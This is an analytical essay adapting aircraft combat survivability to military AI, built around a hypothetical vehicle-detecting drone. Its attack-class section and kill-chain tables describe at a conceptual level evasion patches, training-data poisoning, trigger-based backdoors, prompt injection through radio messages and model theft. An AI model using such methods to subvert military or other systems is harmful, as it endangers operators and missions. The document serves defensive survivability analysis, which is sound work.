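# AI survivability: susceptibility and vulnerability of military AI systems under attack

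## Combat survivability and the parts of a military AI system

Combat survivability is the capability of a military system to avoid or withstand a man-made hostile environment. Engineers analyze it in terms of susceptibility, the inability to avoid being hit, and vulnerability, the inability to withstand a hit. This distinction is best documented for aircraft, but the Defense Department's introductory course, DSIAC's *Aircraft Combat Survivability 101*, now also has a lesson on land, sea and space systems.

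The same split can be applied to AI-enabled systems, meaning military systems that use a trained model for part of their work, together with their sensors, data, software, hardware and operators. An enemy can attack such a system through its model, for instance by corrupting its training data or by showing its camera a pattern that causes errors. The defender can try to keep these attacks from reaching the model, and to keep the mission going if one does. No standard text yet sets this out for AI, so anyone applying the method has to start from the aircraft version.

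### From aircraft losses to a discipline

Between 1964 and 1973 the United States lost about 5,000 aeroplanes and helicopters in combat in Southeast Asia. *Combining safety and survivability* (Ball, 2010) puts the loss rate at roughly one per 1,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), compared with about 15 per 1,000 for the B-17 bomber in the Second World War. Total losses were high despite the low rate because there were so many sorties, roughly five million if these figures are right.

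The armed services responded in 1971 by chartering a Joint Technical Coordinating Group on Aircraft Survivability (JTCG/AS). Its history appears in *Joint Aircraft Survivability Program (JASP)*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational and live-fire testing. The group first worked on making aircraft harder to detect and better able to withstand a hit. Later it added modelling and simulation and helped set up a formal curriculum at the Naval Postgraduate School. In 2003 a joint programme office replaced the group and absorbed the teams that inspect damaged aircraft in the field.

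The field developed a shared vocabulary early. General Dynamics drafted definitions for JTCG/AS, which published them as a proposed military standard, *Aircraft Nonnuclear Survivability/Vulnerability Terms* (1976). The Defense Department issued a standard for the discipline in 1981. Ball, who started the first graduate course in the subject in 1978, published a textbook in 1985 that follows the Defense Department standard, according to the bookseller Pen and Sword. A second edition, *The fundamentals of aircraft combat survivability analysis and design*, came out in 2003. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Research Faculty* page lists the book as the only textbook on the subject.

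Congress required live-fire testing in a law that an official annual report, *Live Fire Test & Evaluation*, dates to fiscal year 1986. The report describes the law's purpose as a timely assessment of how well a system survives, with particular attention to casualties among its users. In a related joint programme, the services fired foreign and American munitions at weapon systems loaded as they would be for combat. Congressional auditors examined that programme in GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) and found some of the testing as much as two years behind schedule.

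A later test of this kind was planned to measure only the effects of a hit, not its likelihood. The Joint Aircraft Survivability Program Office (2011) described plans to fire a shoulder-launched missile into a large jet engine running at climb power. The engineers would control the point of impact, the speed and the delay before detonation. They would then measure the lost thrust and enter the damage into a NASA flight simulation to see whether the aircraft could still land.

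Pentagon acquisition guidance, in *Survivability and Susceptibility*, makes survivability a mandatory performance parameter for manned systems and a possible one for unmanned systems. It directs the systems engineer to describe how the design reduces both susceptibility and vulnerability, and how the programme tracks progress on each. AcqNotes' *Evaluation of Survivability* explains that the live-fire law similarly does not require survivability tests for unmanned vehicles, though programmes should still assess them. Both rules grew out of concern for crews, so they fit AI poorly, since many of the systems that rely most on a trained model carry no crew. The Pentagon has at least widened the range of threats it tests against. Its current manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), absorbed earlier memoranda on cyber assessments,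 electromagnetic effects and cloud computing.

Ball says that American aircraft losses in combat have fallen dramatically since Vietnam and credits the emphasis on survivability. He is probably right in part, but later wars also differed in length, opponents and air defences, and his article does not separate the effects of those differences from the effects of better design.

### Avoiding a hit and withstanding one

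In *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability (ACCS)*, a tutorial that extends aircraft combat survivability to cyber attack, Bryant says an aircraft avoids an attack when no damage mechanism from a warhead, such as a fragment or a blast wave, physically hits it. It withstands an attack when, after a hit, it "eventually functions, while in flight, at a useful or acceptable level". Susceptibility is the inability to avoid an attack, and vulnerability is the inability to withstand one. DOT&E's *Integrated Survivability Assessment*, which is official test guidance, equates susceptibility with the probability of a hit and vulnerability with the probability of a kill given a hit.

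A jammer lowers an aircraft's susceptibility by sending out radio noise or false echoes, so that an enemy radar loses its track and the missile misses. It cannot limit the damage once a fragment has gone through the skin. A self-sealing fuel tank lowers vulnerability because its lining swells on contact with fuel and closes a small hole before much can leak out and catch fire. The tank does not change the chance that a fragment hits the aircraft. An aircraft with an excellent jammer and an ordinary tank is therefore hard to hit but can still catch fire easily if it is hit.

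Both devices have drawbacks, at least in added weight, so a programme has to decide how much of each to include. The joint programme funds both kinds of work. DOT&E reports that in fiscal year 2023 the programme delivered new electronic attack techniques against advanced radars and tested a design method that cut the weight of self-sealing fuel bladders by up to 35 percent.

Withstanding a hit also takes more than ordinary reliability engineering. Ball gives the example of two pumps installed side by side. If one wears out, the other takes over, which is enough for a safety engineer. In combat, a fragment that destroys one pump may also destroy the other, or debris from the first may destroy the second. Survivability engineers therefore ask for redundancy with separation, which means placing the spare somewhere else. After the usual analysis of how parts fail, they also analyze how damage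 spreads from one part to another.

An attrition kill is the permanent loss of an aircraft. In a mission kill, the aircraft fails to complete its mission but returns and can fly again. A fighter that turns back because a fragment destroyed its radar over the target has suffered a mission kill. Bryant expects most successful cyber attacks on aircraft to cause mission kills, because most parts of a combat aircraft are needed for the mission, and these are easier to attack than the parts that keep it in the air. He still gives priority to attacks that could destroy the aircraft.

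Some engineers divide survivability into four parts instead of two. They add detectability, meaning how easily an enemy can see, hear or pick up the system on radar, and recoverability, meaning the ability to restore function after a hit. Naval engineers have good reason to treat recoverability separately, since a ship's crew may have hours to fight fires and pump out water. The two-part version covers both additions. Detectability falls under susceptibility, because an aircraft that nobody detects is unlikely to be hit, and the word "eventually" in the definition of withstanding allows for repair. Software offers more scope for repair than hardware does. Bryant points out that a crew cannot patch most physical damage in flight, whereas an aircraft could reload clean code over compromised code while in the air.

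Cybersecurity specialists use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as an unchecked input or a default password, while survivability engineers use it to mean the inability to withstand a hit. Bryant thinks neither group is likely to give up its definition and that the result is confusion. Official usage also blurs the terms. The acquisition guidance quoted above defines susceptibility as openness to attack through "inherent weaknesses", which is close to what cybersecurity writers call vulnerability. The simplest remedy is to call an exploitable flaw a weakness and keep "vulnerability" for what happens after a hit.

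### From training data to operator: a drone that recognises vehicles

A hit on an aircraft is something that strikes its skin, but an AI-enabled system has no such obvious boundary, so it helps to follow one from end to end. The example used here is a hypothetical small reconnaissance drone, made of ordinary parts, that finds enemy vehicles and reports them. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes the general chain for a military AI system: sensors and other sources supply data, software cleans and sorts it, algorithms process it, people work with the results, and the mission depends on what those people do.

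Long before the drone takes off, someone collects many thousands of aerial photographs to train its model. Some come from earlier flights, some are bought, and some perhaps come from public collections. People draw a box around each vehicle and label it as a tank, a truck or a bus. Everything the model learns about vehicles comes from these labelled photographs.

A training program then runs the model on the pictures, compares the model's boxes with the human ones, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output) until the boxes mostly agree. Developers usually start with a published model that already handles everyday photographs and train it further on their own pictures. This saves time, but an enemy may be able to download the same published model.

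When the model passes its tests, the developers package it with the software that runs it and put the package in a repository. A technician may then load it onto the drone as an update from a maintenance laptop or a portable data device, or the drone may receive it over a radio link. Bryant lists all three delivery routes among the ways a cyber attack can reach an aircraft, along with the supply chain and the mission-planning computers. The model needs repeated updates because enemy vehicles change their paint and the ground changes with the seasons, and each new version follows the same path to the drone.

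In flight, the camera captures frames. Software resizes each frame and corrects its brightness, and the model returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between zero and one. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. Even without enemy interference, the system can miss a tank or detect one that is not there. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but increases missed tanks.

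The remaining boxes go to an operator on the ground, who sees them drawn over the video and decides what to report. Suppose the ground station also runs a language model that combines the detections with incoming radio messages and drafts a short summary. The operator reads the summary, perhaps checks the video, and passes the result up the chain of command. If things go well, the commander learns where the vehicles are, and the footage goes back to the developers for the next round of training. The enemy can therefore slightly influence what the next model learns by choosing what to place in the camera's view.

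### The main classes of attack

An attacker can target each stage of this chain. In evasion, the attacker crafts an input, such as a pattern on the roof of a truck, that makes an otherwise sound model give a wrong output. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model passes its ordinary tests. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model is supposed to treat as information, such as a radio message that reaches the drone's ground station, and the model follows them. Tampering with software or weights means changing the code around the model, or the model's stored numbers, after training. In model theft, the attacker obtains a working copy of the model by taking its files or by training an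 imitation on its answers to many inputs.

These classes overlap because some are named for the method of attack and others for its result. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the weights, and the finished model may look much the same either way. Other writers also classify the attacks differently. Bastian uses three classes, poisoning, evasion and model inversion, and defines model inversion to include both rebuilding a model by probing it and working out what its training data looked like.

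Model theft differs from the other attacks because a stolen copy does not by itself make the drone miss anything. It matters because the attacker can use the copy to prepare other attacks, and a rough copy may be enough. Bastian describes an evaluation with two face-recognition networks of different design, trained on separate portions of the same collection of photographs. The evaluators altered images to fool one network, which stood in for the attacker's copy, and then tried them on the other across 100,000 pairs of pictures. The second network performed substantially worse, although the attack had not used its internals. A system that matches still photographs is easier to attack than a moving camera at altitude, so the effect may not be as large on a drone. Still, keeping a model's weights secret gives it only limited protection. Bastian also remarked in 2022 that most AI developers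 who thought about resilience at all were thinking about the inputs they expected, not about inputs or probing from an adversary.

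## What counts as a hit and a kill on an AI system

To estimate how often evasion, data poisoning and prompt injection hit a military AI system, an analyst first needs a rule for what counts as a hit. This is easy for an aircraft, because a fragment either strikes the skin or misses. The attacks on software have little in common physically, so someone has to choose the rule.

### From aircraft to cyber attack to AI

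In *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Weinman (2020) argued that cyber weapons do damage in a fundamentally different way from guns and missiles, but that engineers could adapt the existing survivability concepts instead of starting again. Weinman redefined a set of terms and proposed a new kill chain (the sequence of steps a weapon must complete to destroy its target) and 12 concepts for improving survivability. Bryant's tutorial also has 12 such concepts, six for avoiding a cyber attack and six for withstanding one, and it prints the aircraft and cyber definitions side by side.

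Bryant counts a hit when an attacker gets into the aircraft's internal systems, modifies them and implants a mechanism that then activates. Malicious code in the avionics that never runs is therefore not a hit. He considers only effects on the aircraft in flight, so an attack on a maintenance laptop matters only as a path to the aircraft.

This definition cannot be applied to AI unchanged, because an evasion attack requires no access to the drone's software. On a literal reading of Bryant, a drone whose model fails because of a painted truck roof counts as having avoided the attack. The AI definition must therefore drop the access condition and keep the activation condition.

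| | Aircraft | Aircraft under cyber attack (Bryant) | AI-enabled system (transposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the harm | A warhead's damage mechanism, such as a fragment or blast | An implanted malfunction mechanism | A malicious mechanism: whatever an attacker uses to make the model fail, such as a crafted input, poisoned data, altered weights or tampered code |
| Hit | At least one damage mechanism strikes the aircraft | An attacker gets in and modifies internal systems, and at least one implanted mechanism activates | A malicious mechanism is active in what the model processes during a mission, whether or not the output changes |
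| First effect | Physical damage | Component dysfunction | Model error: a wrong, missing or unusable output |
| Susceptibility | Inability to avoid a hit | Inability to avoid access, modification and activation | Inability to keep malicious mechanisms out of what the model processes; measured by P(H), the probability of a hit |
| Vulnerability | Inability to go on functioning in flight, eventually and at an acceptable level, after a hit | The same, after activation | Inability to go on with the mission, eventually and at an acceptable level, after a hit; measured by P(K\|H), the probability of a kill given a hit |
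| Kill | Permanent loss of the aircraft (attrition kill) or failure of the mission (mission kill) | The same | Permanent loss of the system or loss of the mission, as a result of a hit |

The last column adapts these definitions to AI systems because nobody appears to have published an AI version, though an unpublished or restricted paper may well exist.

The closest official text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual requires these systems to undergo the same survivability testing as other equipment, with tests that include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation (querying a model to get information out of it) and extraction. It lists these attacks but does not separate those that a system fails to avoid from those that it fails to withstand. Its glossary also defines extraction as retrieving information from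 data with AI techniques, which describes ordinary data analysis better than it describes an attack.

Latent AI's white paper *AI Under Fire* uses "AI survivability" to mean adaptability. The company, which sells software for running models on drones and other field devices, wants soldiers to be able to retune a model in the field. It also wants the model to run efficiently on different hardware, suit local conditions and work with other systems. These are reasonable requirements. A model that soldiers can retune would recover sooner after the enemy repaints its tanks, which is one of the company's examples. But the definition doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend money on avoiding attacks or on withstanding them.

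In the table, "what the model processes" means the data and the stored numbers, or weights, that the model computes with. On the reconnaissance drone, software shrinks every frame before the model receives it. A pattern hits if even a faint smudge of it survives the shrinking, and misses if it disappears completely. Because weights are included, poisoned training data can cause a hit long after it was collected. The hit begins when the model starts running on a mission if the poisoning has made it worse at everything, or when a particular type of truck enters the view if the poisoning affects only that type.

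An attack can hit an AI system without changing its output. Similarly, an aircraft that flies home with a hole in its wing and every system working has still taken a hit, and engineers have to count it to have a record of the hits the design withstood. Repeated exposure on one mission counts as one hit, even if an adversarial patch stays in view for several hundred frames, because P(H) is the chance that a mission includes at least one hit.

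### Five cases

The easiest case is a printed patch that the enemy has laid on a truck roof in a drone's search area. If the patch appears in the camera's frame, the drone has taken a hit, even if its model labels the truck correctly. If trees cover the patch or the drone passes a kilometre to the east, the drone has avoided the hit, possibly by luck. Susceptibility includes luck for aircraft too, so a missile that misses because the pilot happened to turn is counted as a miss.

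A backdoor that nobody has triggered is a harder case. If a model has flown forty missions with a backdoor in it and has never met the trigger, it has taken no hits under the activation rule. Many security specialists would find this perverse, because the attacker has already compromised the model. Bryant is not entirely consistent about it either. On a later slide, he describes vulnerability reduction as improving the ability to withstand "successfully implanted malicious functionality", which would mean that the hit occurs when the backdoor is planted rather than when it is triggered.

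The activation rule still seems better for a model. A dormant backdoor doesn't change the model's output, so a mission with a dormant backdoor has had nothing to withstand. The backdoor does make a hit much more likely, because the attacker now only has to show the model the trigger, so finding and removing it reduces susceptibility. However, the rule doesn't count every loss a backdoor can cause. If the army grounds its drones for a month because it has discovered a backdoor, or because an enemy has spread a rumour of one, it loses every mission it had planned for that month, but none of these losses counts as a kill because no hit caused them.

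An inflatable tank that a model reports as real counts as a hit, even if it would also fool a person looking at the same video. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence white paper, lists decoys alongside spoofed sensors and biased training data as conditions that an adversary can exploit. One could argue that a decoy is not an attack on AI, since armies used decoys long before neural networks and the model has done no worse than a human observer, but the commander still receives the false report that the enemy placed the decoy to cause.

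An operator who checks the video is part of the system and may notice a patch that fools only the model. A decoy fools the operator too, so P(K|H), the probability of a kill given a hit, is higher for decoys than for patches. Training the model more may do little to lower that probability, but adding a heat sensor might if the decoy is cold.

If decoys count as hits, camouflage nets do too, and nearly every mission against a competent enemy will then include a hit. A commander would learn very little from a single figure for P(H). Reporting each kind of threat separately solves this problem, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which governs survivability testing in general, already requires testers to do so.

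Stealing the weights of a drone's model is not a hit, because the theft doesn't change what the model processes. Other frameworks give theft more prominence. *Cyber Survivability*, an article by Wilson, an engineer at the SURVICE Engineering Company, lists information theft, denial of service and deception as the three main goals of cyber attackers.

Using the stolen copy to prepare patches does not make an enemy more likely to get one in front of the camera, but it makes the model more likely to make an error when one appears. Such theft therefore raises vulnerability and leaves susceptibility roughly unchanged. A locked server keeps attackers out, but much of its benefit may come from helping the drone withstand patches.

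The last case is a bomb that destroys the ground station's computer. In the everyday sense, the bomb hits the AI-enabled system and probably kills it. Under the definition in the table, though, this is not a hit, because nothing malicious entered what the model was processing. Ordinary survivability analysis already covers bombs and protections against them, such as thicker walls and a spare computer in another building, so counting bombs under AI as well would count the same losses twice. Bryant handles aircraft this way, treating kinetic, cyber and directed-energy attacks as separate branches of combat survivability. Attacks on models would form another branch, overlapping considerably with cyber.

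Jamming is a hit on the model if radio noise corrupts the pictures on their way to it, but a communications problem if the noise cuts the operator off from a model that is working normally.

### Is the line arbitrary?

A sceptic could say that all this depends on which event the analyst calls a "hit", because an attack is a series of events and the analyst could choose any of them. The arithmetic supports this objection. In an invented case, the drone flies 100 missions over an area where the enemy uses patches, and a patch comes into view on 60 of them. The model makes an error on half of those 60 missions, and 60 percent of the 30 errors lose the mission, for a total of 18 losses.

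If the hit occurs when the patch enters the frame, P(H) is 60/100 and P(K|H) is 18/60:

0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

If the hit occurs only when the model makes an error, P(H) is 30/100 and P(K|H) is 18/30:

0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The product stays the same because the model's error rate of 0.5 has moved from one factor to the other. A commander who only wants to know how many missions to expect to lose can ignore the question.

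The choice matters when people divide up the work. Suppose the developer retrains the model and halves the error rate to 0.25, so that only 9 missions in 100 fail. If hits count from entry, vulnerability falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and susceptibility stays at 0.6. If hits count from the error, susceptibility falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and vulnerability stays at 0.6. If the developer's contract caps vulnerability at 0.2, the retrained model meets the cap only when hits count from entry.

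On the second count, vulnerability covers only what happens after a wrong output, so the developer could fairly answer that it is the responsibility of whoever trains the operators. The people responsible for susceptibility, who plan the routes and guard the training data, would have to answer for a neural network's error rate, which they cannot change.

Counting a hit from entry is better than counting it from a model error. It matches aircraft practice, in which the hit occurs when the fragment strikes, and a broken pump is part of the resulting damage. A model error corresponds to the broken pump. Counting from entry also covers attacks that end a mission without causing a model error. For example, an operator may notice the strange pattern of a patch on a roof, suspect an attack and turn the drone back. If hits began with model errors, this would be a kill without a hit, which the definition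 of a kill rules out.

Entry is harder to observe, however. Somebody checking the report may notice a wrong label, but a patch that had no effect will go unnoticed unless somebody searches the footage for it. Bryant notes a similar difficulty with cyber weapons, which attackers are likely to hide on purpose. Records from real operations will therefore miss many of the harmless hits. An analyst who relies on these records will underestimate P(H) and overestimate P(K|H), and may conclude that the model is more fragile than it is.

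### Vulnerability, robustness and resilience

People in cybersecurity, machine learning and systems engineering work on the same problems but use different terms, and give some of the shared terms different meanings. The meanings of "vulnerability" clash even within a single official form. In the general survivability manual, the Department of Defense explains susceptibility as "prevent", vulnerability as "mitigate" and recoverability as "recover". Under vulnerability, testers must report how well the system performed its mission during and after an attack, as a survivability engineer would expect. Under the same heading, they must also list the system's known software flaws, with severity scores and patching status, as a cybersecurity specialist would expect. The two reports can easily disagree, because a system with many known flaws may carry on with its mission if it has a good backup,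 and a short list doesn't rule out failure at the first hit.

Bryant offers the neatest translation. In his scheme, cybersecurity is the work of reducing susceptibility, and cyber resiliency is the work of reducing vulnerability.

"Susceptible" also has more than one meaning. Machine-learning researchers often write that a neural network is susceptible to adversarial examples (inputs that somebody has altered to cause errors), meaning that it makes mistakes when given one. A survivability engineer would call this vulnerability. The older acquisition guidance is closer to the researchers' usage, because it refers to inherent weaknesses and treats susceptibility as a property of the system. P(H), however, depends on the circumstances. The drone in the invented case has a P(H) of 0.6, but the same drone would have a P(H) of zero over an area where the enemy had no patches and no other means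 of reaching the system. *Survivability and Susceptibility* also counts lightning and solar storms among the hostile environments it covers under vulnerability, whereas combat survivability covers only what an enemy does.

Robustness is a narrower idea that covers nothing after the model's output. The Department of Defense lists robustness against adversarial inputs as a measure of a model's performance, along with accuracy, precision and recall. In survivability terms, this is the chance that a hit causes no model error, which was 0.5 in the invented case before the retraining. If the operators had caught every error in time, the drone's model would have been no more robust, even though its vulnerability would have been zero. The Department also uses "robustness" to mean a model's ability to cope with new terrain or weather, with no enemy involved, and Latent AI uses it to mean choosing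 the right mix of models for the conditions.

Resilience is the broadest and least settled term. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) surveys what it calls an emerging field and covers both attacks and "other environmental influences". *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review that proposes a formal definition, criticizes earlier authors for either ignoring the concept or understanding it in very different ways.

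The difference can decide whether a mission counts as a success. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* defines resilient AI as AI that stays within its validated envelope, the conditions for which testers have checked it. The system continually assesses its own computing power, energy, bandwidth and confidence, and if something is wrong, it falls back on cautious behaviour that its designers set in advance. A drone that encounters a patch, loses confidence and circles until its operator takes over has been resilient in this sense, but it has also suffered a mission kill if the enemy column drives away in the meantime.

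The Pentagon's research and engineering office has funded a project on this subject at Virginia Tech, called FAIREST. The project's final report is *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), from SERC, a research network for systems engineering. In a later summary, SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), project leader Emma Meno defines operational resilience as the ability "to resist, absorb, recover and/or adapt in the face of adversity" that could compromise functions the mission needs. She distinguishes this from robustness, which only limits the loss of performance, because resilience also covers how the system changes as conditions change. The project concentrates on the period between a drop in an AI system's performance and the engineering of a new solution,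 which the survivability definition covers only with the word "eventually".

Meno's four verbs (resist, absorb, recover and adapt) do not correspond directly to the two halves of survivability, avoiding a hit and withstanding one. Absorbing and recovering are part of withstanding. Resisting could mean keeping an attack out or being unaffected by one that gets in. Adapting mostly helps on later missions, so it changes P(H) or P(K|H) for those missions and not for the current one.

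FAIREST's classification of disturbances includes both adversarial and non-adversarial kinds. The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated minefield crossing in poor visibility, and SERC lists modelling cyber attacks as future work. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* also covers both adversarial threats and the risks that come simply from using AI in the field.

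Survivability engineers have good reason to distinguish natural degradation from enemy attack. Fog and a smokescreen may degrade a drone's picture equally, but fog depends on the weather, while an enemy who has studied the drone will lay smoke where its model performs worst. A tester can estimate the effect of fog from weather records, but has no similar records for predicting where an enemy will lay smoke.

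Wilson goes to the other extreme and leaves out avoidance. He lists susceptibility as one of four elements of traditional survivability, but he defines cyber survivability as the ability to remain mission capable after a cyberattack. He tells engineers to assume that attacks will occur and to concentrate on finishing the mission. If "attack" here means a hit, he is measuring 1 − P(K|H), which is 0.7 for the drone before retraining. The drone's chance of surviving a mission in the area is 0.82, because on 40 missions in 100 it never meets a patch. Wilson's figure is useful for designing backups, but deciding whether to send the drone requires the 0.82 figure.

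### How far AI survivability is a discipline

In 2020 Weinman called aircraft cyber survivability a new design discipline because it had new definitions, a kill chain, a list of concepts and a way of modelling attacks. AI survivability could meet that standard, since most of these can be adapted to AI. It also has an official testing requirement, research funding and a literature on attacks. But for now its method is borrowed from aircraft engineering, and unlike aircraft survivability it has no founding text, agreed vocabulary, course or textbook.

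The most serious gap is in evidence. Aircraft engineers began with thousands of losses in Southeast Asia and could inspect the damage. Bryant concedes that nobody has yet used cyber weapons against aircraft on a large scale, and the record for attacks on military models is probably thinner. In *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, introduced a programme called SABER on the grounds that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the inner workings of the AI. It warned that such results may not show how well the attacks would work in real operations. The results could overstate or understate the threat, since a real enemy has less access than a laboratory researcher but more time and a stronger motive.

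DARPA officials also warned that there was no way to assess AI systems already in service for weaknesses to cyber attack, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare*. SABER is meant to assemble a team with the techniques and tools to assess them.

Official test procedures also cover only some kinds of AI. The Department of Defense manual on AI concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would apply to the drone's vehicle detector but not to the ground station's language model, which drafts the summaries and is the part most exposed to prompt injection.

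Systems that plan and act for themselves will be even harder to assess. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that they challenge the testing assumptions that inputs can be specified, behaviour is repeatable and evidence stays current. Live-fire testing of aircraft relies on similar assumptions. Engineers can shoot at a fuel tank in March and expect an identical tank to behave much the same in June, but if developers retrain a model in April, the March results are for a model that the army no longer uses.

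## The chain of probabilities from attempted attack to lost mission

On any mission a system either survives or suffers a kill, so its probability of survival, P(S), is one minus its probability of a kill, P(K). A kill is by definition the result of a hit, so every mission that ends in a kill is also a mission with a hit. The share of missions that end in a kill is therefore the share that include a hit, multiplied by the share of those that end in a kill:

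P(S) = 1 − P(K) = 1 − P(H) × P(K|H)

For the reconnaissance drone in the earlier invented case, before its retraining, this gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.82.

Both factors are necessary, but Barnett (2022) argues in *Applying the Tenets of Aircraft Combat Survivability to Achieve Cyber Resilience* that Pentagon cyber policy in effect estimates neither. Barnett, the cyber integration lead at the Army's Program Executive Office, Aviation, says the policy follows office IT in assuming that an attacker already has access to the system and that any compromise will be catastrophic. These assumptions set P(H) and P(K|H) to 1 for every weakness on every aircraft, so nobody can tell which weakness to fix first. Barnett points out that exposure to attack varies a lot with an aircraft's connections and surroundings, and that a function that is critical in one phase of a mission may not matter in another.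 For example, the drone's detector could mislabel every truck on the way to the search area without doing any harm.

### Five steps to a hit

P(H) is hard to estimate in one go because an attack has to get through several stages before it hits anything. Bryant's tutorial on aircraft and cyber attack divides it into five steps, modelled on the steps by which a missile finds and strikes an aircraft:

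P(H) = P(A) × P(D|A) × P(L|D) × P(I|L) × P(H|I)

A means the enemy has an active weapon, D means it has detected the target, L means it has launched the attack, and I means it has implanted the malicious mechanism. H means something has triggered the mechanism, which completes the hit. For instance, P(L|D) is the probability that the enemy launches an attack given that it has detected the target.

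The formula applies the chain rule of probability, which *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer and colleagues, 2025) uses to build a general model. Under this rule, the probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. A step in a kill chain can succeed only if the step before it did, so any step's success means that all the earlier ones succeeded too. The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, and they aren't, because one failure ends the chain. In the paper's six-step example, three steps have a 0.9 probability of success and three have 0.8, so the whole chain succeeds only 37 percent of the time.

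The last two columns of the table adapt Bryant's steps to two kinds of attack on the drone's model.

| Step | Aircraft under cyber attack (Bryant) | Adversarial patch on a truck roof | Backdoor planted through training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, P(A) | The enemy has a cyber weapon and is searching for the aircraft | The enemy has a pattern that fools this kind of detector | The enemy has altered photographs that can plant a backdoor |
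| Detected, P(D\|A) | The enemy finds the aircraft in cyberspace | The enemy learns where the drones will search | The enemy learns where the developers get their photographs |
| Launched, P(L\|D) | The enemy picks a path and sends the weapon | The enemy lays patches on trucks in that area | The enemy slips the photographs into that source |
| Implanted, P(I\|L) | The weapon gets inside and installs its payload | A patch is still in place when the drone arrives | The photographs pass screening, and the trained model contains the backdoor |
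| Triggered, P(H\|I) | The payload activates | The patch enters the frame and survives the resizing | The trigger enters the frame during a mission |

The steps do not match every attack exactly. An enemy using a patch implants nothing in the drone, so "implanted" must mean that the patch is in position. Some attacks also skip a step. If an enemy paints the pattern on all its trucks, it does not need to know where the drones fly, and the analyst can set P(D|A) to 1. Adams and colleagues note that a standard military kill chain requires every step, but not all attackers use every step of the cyber version.

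The two AI attacks also differ in timing. An enemy may lay patches and fool a drone with them on the same afternoon. With a backdoor, the first four steps happen once, perhaps a year before the drone flies, and only the fifth recurs on each mission. The model in Adams and colleagues does not include the time between steps. The omission is harmless when analyzing a single mission, but it matters a good deal for a fleet.

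### Bryant's worked example

Bryant had cyber experts score a scenario, then score it again with a defence added. For each step, they gave a range they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

| Probability | Mean | 90% range | Mean with intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A), weapon active | 0.791 | 0.728 to 0.854 | 0.791 |
| P(D\|A), target detected | 0.644 | 0.580 to 0.708 | 0.644 |
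| P(L\|D), attack launched | 0.649 | 0.581 to 0.717 | 0.649 |
| P(I\|L), mechanism implanted | 0.663 | 0.597 to 0.730 | 0.300 |
| P(H\|I), mechanism triggered | 0.819 | 0.759 to 0.880 | 0.819 |
| P(K\|H), kill given a hit | 0.900 | 0.868 to 0.932 | 0.900 |

Multiplying the first five means gives the probability of a hit, and multiplying that by the sixth gives the probability of a kill:

P(H) = 0.791 × 0.644 × 0.649 × 0.663 × 0.819 ≈ 0.18

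P(K) = 0.18 × 0.90 ≈ 0.16

In this example, the aircraft is not very susceptible, because the attack has to get through five steps. But it is extremely vulnerable, since nine out of ten hits cause the loss of the aircraft or its mission.

Multiplying the means gives a single estimate of P(K) but doesn't show how uncertain it is. Bryant therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each of the six probabilities from the experts' ranges and multiplies the six values. Thousands of repetitions produce a spread of plausible values for P(K), with a mean of 16.15 percent and a 90 percent range from 12.7 to 19.6 percent.

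That range is probably too narrow. It is roughly the result of drawing each of the six values independently, so that high values for some steps tend to offset low values for others. But the experts may be wrong in the same direction at every step, for instance because they all overrate the enemy. P(K) would be 9.6 percent if all six true values were at the bottom of their ranges and 26 percent if all six were at the top.

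The defence in the second scoring was an intrusion detection system, which watches traffic on the main avionics bus (the data line that the aircraft's electronic equipment shares) for signs of an attack. The experts lowered the probability of implantation from 0.663 to 0.300 and left the other steps unchanged. P(H) fell from 0.18 to 0.08, and P(K) fell from 16.15 to 7.30 percent, with a new range of 5.4 to 9.2 percent. The two ranges don't overlap, so on these figures the improvement is larger than the uncertainty.

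However, the result depends entirely on one revised guess by people who knew what the new device was for. The calculation also omits the cost of the device, and Bryant says elsewhere in the tutorial that building monitoring into an aircraft is very difficult and expensive. It omits false alarms too: if the system reports an attack that isn't happening and the crew turns back, the mission fails, but this doesn't count towards P(K) because there was no hit.

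The 16 percent figure illustrates the method and should not be taken literally. It would mean 160 kills per 1,000 missions, more than ten times the loss rate Ball gives for the B-17 bomber in the Second World War, although many of those kills would be mission kills. Weinman's thesis uses the same chain to compare survivability features.

### Splitting vulnerability in two for an AI system

Bryant leaves P(K|H) as a single number. For an AI system it helps to divide it, because a hit has to do two things to cause a typical kill. It has to make the model produce a wrong output, and the wrong output has to get past the rest of the system and spoil the mission. If E stands for a model error, then:

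P(K|H) = P(E|H) × P(K|E)

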